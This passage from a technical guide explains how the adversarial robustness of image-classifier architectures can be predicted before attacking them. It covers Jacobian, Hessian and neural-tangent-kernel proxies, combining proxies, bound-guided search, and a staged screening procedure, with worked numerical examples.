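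Robust accuracy changed by 14 to 17 points with training and by 1 to 8 points with structure. The two larger structural differences come from networks of very different sizes. Earlier comparisons at matched size and training found gaps of up to 5.4 points under AutoAttack, so the ResNet-50 result is at the low end of that range.

The ratio between these spreads depends on which networks a researcher includes. Including ordinary training would widen the first spread to more than 60 points. Including every cell in NAS-Bench-201 would widen the second to about 30 under FGSM, because some cells barely work. The training pairs also differ in several ways at once. The weaker WRN-34-10 used a method designed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, so the 17 points reflect that saving as well as progress in training methods.

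## Predicting fragility before an attack is run

When the training method is fixed, choosing a better design raises robust accuracy by a few percentage points. The direct way to find that design is to train every candidate adversarially, which Feng and colleagues report takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. A measurement that identified fragile designs early would let a designer discard most candidates after a few seconds of computation each.

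Researchers have proposed four main predictors of fragility. Two describe how the network responds near an input, one describes how it will learn, and one compares the signals that clean and attacked images produce inside it. People often call a predictor a zero-cost proxy if it needs only an untrained network.

### The size of the Jacobian

A classifier turns an input into one score per class. The input-output Jacobian is the table of slopes between them: each entry is the rate at which one class score z_c changes as one input value x_i changes. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm:

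$$\|J(x)\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two classes:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_1 = 2h_1 + h_2, \quad z_2 = 2h_2 - h_1$$

At the input (0.6, 0.2), both hidden units are on, so the scores are z₁ = 3x₁ − x₂ = 1.6 and z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ = 1.2, and the network chooses class 1. The Jacobian has rows (3, −1) and (1, 3), and its Frobenius norm is √20 ≈ 4.5. The gap between the scores is 2x₁ − 4x₂ = 0.4. An attacker who may move each input by up to ε can shrink this gap by 6ε, so the attack can change the label once ε exceeds about 0.067.

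At (0.2, 0.6), the first hidden unit is off. The scores are 0.8 and 1.6, the Jacobian's rows are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and its norm is only √10 ≈ 3.2. By these slopes, an attacker can shrink the gap of 0.8 by 2ε, so closing it would take ε = 0.4. But an attacker who raises x₁ and lowers x₂ switches the first hidden unit on once ε passes 0.2. The gap then closes much faster, and the label flips just above ε = 0.33. The Jacobian is accurate for small attacks but doesn't account for larger ones that turn units on or off.

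The norm also leaves out the gap and, like the size of the gradient, grows with the scale of the scores. The CLEVER score avoids both problems by dividing the gap by the steepest slope found for it near the input. The result estimates the distance to a wrong label. According to *HERCULES*, a search method called REASON evaluates its candidates with this score, which doesn't depend on any particular attack.

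Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class. Jung and colleagues used an estimate that takes less computation, based on random combinations of the class scores. They averaged the norm over ten batches of 256 images, for an untrained and a trained copy of every design in NAS-Bench-201.

Testing an untrained copy of a network may do little to predict its fragility. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in a broad class of untrained networks, the typical gradient doesn't depend on the wiring. Differences between untrained designs should therefore come mostly from features the proof excludes, such as shortcuts and average pooling.

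### The curvature of the loss

The input Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. Programs find λ_max without computing the whole matrix, by repeatedly measuring how the gradient changes along a trial direction.

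λ_max matters because a loss with a small gradient can still rise quickly if it curves. Feng and colleagues rely on a theorem that the loss under attack tracks λ_max, the curvature in the sharpest direction, when the input gradient points along that direction. They cite measurements of this alignment on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be perfect, of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. The condition therefore roughly holds for adversarially trained networks but not for ordinary ones. There is no reason to expect it to hold for untrained networks, where a predictor that takes little compute would be most useful.

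Jung and colleagues found that the Hessian measure behaved much like the Jacobian measure. The likely reason is that a ReLU network's scores are straight-line functions of the input wherever no unit switches, so the scores have no curvature of their own. All the curvature comes from the loss function. In the two-input example at (0.6, 0.2), the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.60 and class 2 a probability of 0.40. The slope of the gap is (2, −4), and

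$$\lambda_{max} = p_1 p_2 \,\|\nabla(z_1 - z_2)\|_2^2 = 0.24 \times 20 = 4.8$$

The slope of the gap comes directly from the Jacobian, so the two measures share most of their information.

The two measures can still disagree badly. If the scores in the example were 100 times larger, the Jacobian norm would also be 100 times larger, a sign of fragility, but the probability of class 1 would be so close to 1 that λ_max would be about 10⁻¹², a sign of robustness. The larger scores would not change any label. A designer who compares networks on these measures should first put the networks' output scores on a common scale.

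Kamp (2025) proved that when training ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect, the network is guaranteed to be robust near an input but not further away. This flatness concerns the weights instead of the pixels, so it relates only indirectly to the Hessian measure, but the two-input network shows the same limit.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one image affects the network's output on another. For images x_i and x_j, its entry is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights θ:

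$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

If the entry of the kernel K for x_i and x_j is large, a training step that corrects the output for x_j also moves the output for x_i. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so the kernel of the untrained network determines how fast it will learn. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training images, and that pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is training time. The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the speed of the slowest part of learning.

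Suppose a network treats two images almost identically, so that its kernel is the first of these two:

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of K_A are 1.99 and 0.01. If the images belong to different classes, the network's error in telling them apart shrinks at a rate of only 0.01. With K_B, every error shrinks at a rate of 1.

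The smallest eigenvalue of this kernel predicts learning, but it predicts robustness only if the kernel is computed on attacked images. Wu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error under attack for very wide networks with adversarial training, and the bound shrinks as the smallest eigenvalue of such a kernel grows. For pure adversarial training, the kernel uses images that have been attacked twice, with the second attack applied to the result of the first. The network stays untrained during the whole calculation.

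Computing the smallest eigenvalue exactly is slow, so both groups use substitutes. Wu and colleagues use the kernel's Frobenius norm, and Feng and colleagues use the average of its entries, calculated from a sample of the weights in each layer. These substitutes work when kernels differ mostly in overall scale, but otherwise they can reverse the order. K_A has a higher norm than K_B (1.99 against 1.41) and a higher average (0.995 against 0.5), though its smallest eigenvalue is a hundredth of K_B's.

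### RobNet's flow matrices

Guo and colleagues, who designed the RobNet family, used a predictor that needs trained weights and attacked images. For each cell, they multiplied every channel entering the cell by every channel leaving it and averaged the products over all positions in the image. The result is a matrix G that summarises how the cell transforms its signal. The predictor is the squared distance between the matrices for a clean image x and its attacked version x′, averaged over images:

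$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left\| G(x) - G(x') \right\|^2$$

If a cell with a single position receives (1, 2) and outputs (3, 1), its matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If an attack changes the output to (2, 2), the rows become (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the squared distance between the two matrices is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.

In the cells near the output, larger distances went with larger gaps between clean and robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues could therefore reject a candidate using only the weights it inherited from their large shared network, before giving it three passes of adversarial training. This correlation agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that clean and attacked activations nearly coincide in adversarially trained networks. The predictor avoids the fine-tuning but still requires an attack. It also tracks only the gap, which can be small in a poor classifier simply because it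 has little accuracy to lose.

### How well the predictors work

Jung and colleagues compared the Jacobian and Hessian measures with the attack results for all 6,466 ordinarily trained designs. Both measures ranked the designs well for FGSM at every attack size. For the other attacks, they ranked the designs well at small sizes, but this agreement disappeared as the attacks grew, most clearly under APGD. Jung and colleagues recommend the measures as a first approach and advise caution at larger attack sizes.

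Two explanations fit that pattern. The slope at the clean image may be a poor guide to what happens further away, as in the two-input network. Alternatively, the floor effect may leave no variation to predict under larger attacks. The FGSM results avoid the floor effect, but they can't distinguish between these explanations because FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, which gives a gradient measure a built-in advantage in predicting them.

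Feng and colleagues combined the two kinds of measure in a score that multiplies an exponential of the kernel average by an estimate of the curvature, both taken from the untrained network. They report its agreement with robust accuracy as a Kendall correlation. A value of 0.38 means that the score puts 69% of pairs of designs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.38 for all four attacks at a strength of 0.1/255. At greater strengths, it rose to 0.47 under FGSM, weakened under PGD, and vanished under APGD and Square Attack.

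To avoid the floor effect, they adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS search space and repeated the comparison. Their score reached a rank correlation of 0.33, meaning it ordered about two in three pairs of networks correctly. Seven earlier proxies, all designed to predict clean accuracy, ranged from −0.29 to 0.23. The score therefore still predicts robustness without the floor effect, but only weakly.

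The proxy with a correlation of −0.29 used only the kernel average. Feng and colleagues treat a large kernel on clean images as a sign of fragility because they argue that the eigenvalues for clean and attacked images move in opposite directions. Their derivation doesn't establish that relation, since it includes an extra term that can differ for every design, so the measured correlation is better evidence. It may not carry over to other design spaces. In NAS-Bench-201, clean and robust accuracy rank the adversarially trained designs almost identically, so a measure that predicts one should predict the other with the same sign. In that space, Wu and colleagues found that kernels computed on attacked images tracked accuracy notably better than the clean kernel did, and that the advantage grew with the size of the attack.

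#### Combining proxies

Lukasik and colleagues tested whether weak proxies do better together, using 15 that included the Jacobian norm, the Hessian eigenvalue, the number of parameters and the amount of computation per image. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the NAS-Bench-201 designs and tested it on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation between designs that the prediction explains. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. The single proxy in the table is the one that contributed most to the forest, and all attacks are at 1/255.

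| Accuracy predicted | CIFAR-10: one proxy | CIFAR-10: all 15 | Small ImageNet: one proxy | Small ImageNet: all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| FGSM | 0.41 | 0.88 | −0.003 | 0.65 |
| PGD | −0.31 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| APGD | 0.002 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Square Attack | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Combining proxies clearly improves predictions. Robustness was harder to predict than clean accuracy in every comparison except one, where a single proxy predicted APGD accuracy slightly better than clean accuracy on the small version of ImageNet. No proxy is indispensable. When Lukasik and colleagues removed the most important one and predicted clean and PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 jointly, R² fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

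The forest takes much more computation than its inputs, though, because it learned from about 5,200 designs that Dong and Yang had trained and Jung and colleagues had attacked. Anyone who trained and attacked that many designs in a new design space would have little need to predict the rest. Attack results from another set of images may not be a substitute. Jung and colleagues found that after ordinary training, the rankings of designs under multi-step attacks on different image sets had correlations close to zero or even negative. Only the FGSM rankings carried over from one image set to another.

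The proxies partly measure network size. Parameter count and amount of computation were among the best single predictors in the study by Lukasik and colleagues, and Jung and colleagues found that larger networks were generally more robust. A new proxy should have to predict robustness better than parameter count does, but published comparisons often omit that test.

#### Proxies as search tools

*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced another score for untrained networks, which combines how varied a network's patterns of active units are with how consistent its features stay. A table in the supplement compares search methods on the adversarially trained benchmark of Wu and colleagues, by the accuracy of each method's chosen design on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. The random search result comes from Wu and colleagues' own tests, in which the search looked up the clean accuracy of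 150 designs after adversarial training.

| How the design was chosen | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best design in the space | 48.2% |
| Score of Yang and colleagues | 48.1% |
| Eigen, based on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue | 47.1% |
| Score of Feng and colleagues | 47.0% |
| Random search on clean accuracy | 47.0% |
| NASI, another kernel-based method | 37.9% |

The score of Feng and colleagues did exactly as well as the random search, which is a real achievement because the score takes far less computation. Training 150 designs adversarially would take about 276 processor hours on the hardware that Wu and colleagues used. Scoring 1,000 untrained designs takes a little over an hour at the speed *TRNAS* reports for Feng's score, 4.7 seconds per design. The proxies are not interchangeable, however, since NASI lost 10 points.

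Yang and colleagues' near-perfect result is probably easier to achieve than it looks. Their score tends to favor convolutions over pooling, and the ten best designs in this space use 3×3 convolutions on most edges. Picking the largest network might do nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

The proxies have weaker results in the larger DARTS space. Feng and colleagues used a robustness proxy to score 1,000 random designs, adversarially trained the best-scoring one and reported 52.75% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Their average over two runs was 51.98%. A proxy designed for clean accuracy, which measures how differently the hidden units respond to different images, averaged 51.53% with a standard deviation of 0.89. The robustness proxy's advantage is therefore about half a point, well within the noise.

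Proxies can also fail in predictable ways. Most of the top 100 designs by Feng and colleagues' score had no connections that pass a signal on unchanged, and the team concedes that such networks often train badly. The score can't detect this problem because it is calculated only from the starting weights. *TRNAS* reports that the same score gave identical values to designs whose robust accuracies differed by several points. Those values are near 10¹⁰⁰, which suggests the exponential in the formula grew too large for the computer and hit a cap.

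### Searching on a bound directly

DSRNA (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2021) uses robustness measures to guide the search instead of using them as a filter. Like DARTS, it gives each edge a weighted mixture of all the available operations, so the search can adjust the weights by following gradients and, at the end, keep the operations with the largest weights.

Jung and colleagues describe DSRNA as adding one of two measures to the objective that the search maximises. The first is a certified lower bound, a distance around each input within which no change can alter the label. A verification procedure calculates it by tracking the lowest and highest value each unit could take. The second is a Jacobian bound, which rewards mixtures whose scores change slowly with the input. Both are smooth functions of the mixture, so the search can follow their gradients. The certified bound is the stronger guarantee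 because no attack can break it, but it often falls far short of the true distance, so a search can favour designs that are easy to certify over designs that are hard to attack.

Feng and colleagues retrained the DSRNA design and competing designs with the same adversarial training recipe. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, with a perturbation size of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 column.

| Design | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
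|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | 2.0 million | 44.87% | 25.20% | 6.47% |
| DARTS | 3.3 million | 46.79% | 22.65% | 8.53% |
| P-DARTS | 3.4 million | 48.52% | 24.07% | 8.77% |

DARTS and P-DARTS searched only for clean accuracy, yet both beat DSRNA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but DSRNA beat them on CIFAR-100. These results don't show that searching on a bound finds more robust designs than searching on accuracy. They may understate what the bounds contributed, though, because DSRNA's design is the smallest of the three and adversarial training favours larger networks.

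### Why random noise gives no warning

Adding random noise to the test images and counting the new errors is the most obvious quick test, but it gives almost no warning of vulnerability to attack. For example, suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has weights of equal magnitude, and an attacker can just push an image over the decision boundary by changing every colour value by 1/255 in the worst direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their combined effect on the classifier's output is typically 55 times smaller.

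| Size of the random change per value | Typical shift, as a share of what is needed | Chance of flipping the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2% | practically zero |
| 8/255 | 14% | about 2 in a trillion |
| 32/255 | 58% | about 4% |

A tester could try a billion random changes, each eight times larger than the successful attack, and very probably see no error. Errors start to appear only when the noise is large enough for a person to notice easily, and noise that large also disturbs images that are far from any boundary.

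In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton and co-authors (2024) proved that, in high dimensions, it is typical for a classifier to be stable under random changes to its input but unstable under chosen ones. They saw the same behaviour in image classifiers, where small attacks caused errors that even large random noise did not. Even a narrow margin between the data and the decision boundary is enough to hide this weakness from random sampling. Passing a random-noise test is therefore no evidence of robustness to attack, although failing under mild noise does show that a design is fragile.

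### A screening order

The predictors are accurate enough to rule out bad designs but not to identify the best one. This suggests starting with the test that needs the least computation, discarding designs cautiously, and using more computation to test each one that remains.

1. **Check the wiring and count the parameters.** Remove designs in which some node receives no input or no route carries the signal through, then compare the rest within bands of similar size. This is free. The error to avoid is ranking by size across the whole set, because well-designed small networks often beat larger ones, as AdvRush's design beat ResNet-18.

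2. **Score the untrained networks and drop the worst half.** Use several proxies, since they cover for one another. The risk is losing the best design. If scores and accuracies follow a bell-shaped joint distribution with a Kendall correlation of 0.33, the best of 100 designs has about an 8% chance of landing in the bottom half. Keeping only the top tenth would lose it about half the time.

3. **Train the survivors in the ordinary way and compare them.** If adversarial training will follow, rank them by clean accuracy, the best guide in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. It separates good designs from poor ones much better than it orders the best, so near-ties at the top mean little. If the network will be used without adversarial training, run APGD and Square Attack at about 1/255. Ranking by FGSM instead would reward designs that merely mask their gradients.

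4. **Give the leading designs a short adversarial training run.** Three to ten passes through the data will show which ones fail to train at all. This step risks favouring designs that learn quickly over designs that end up more robust, and a single recipe may suit some of them better than others.

5. **Train the last few fully, with several seeds, and attack them with AutoAttack.** Tune the recipe equally hard for each finalist. Picking the highest of several noisy results exaggerates its quality: if five equally good designs vary by 0.4 points between seeds, the apparent winner will look about half a point better than it is. Retraining the winner with new seeds gives an unbiased figure.
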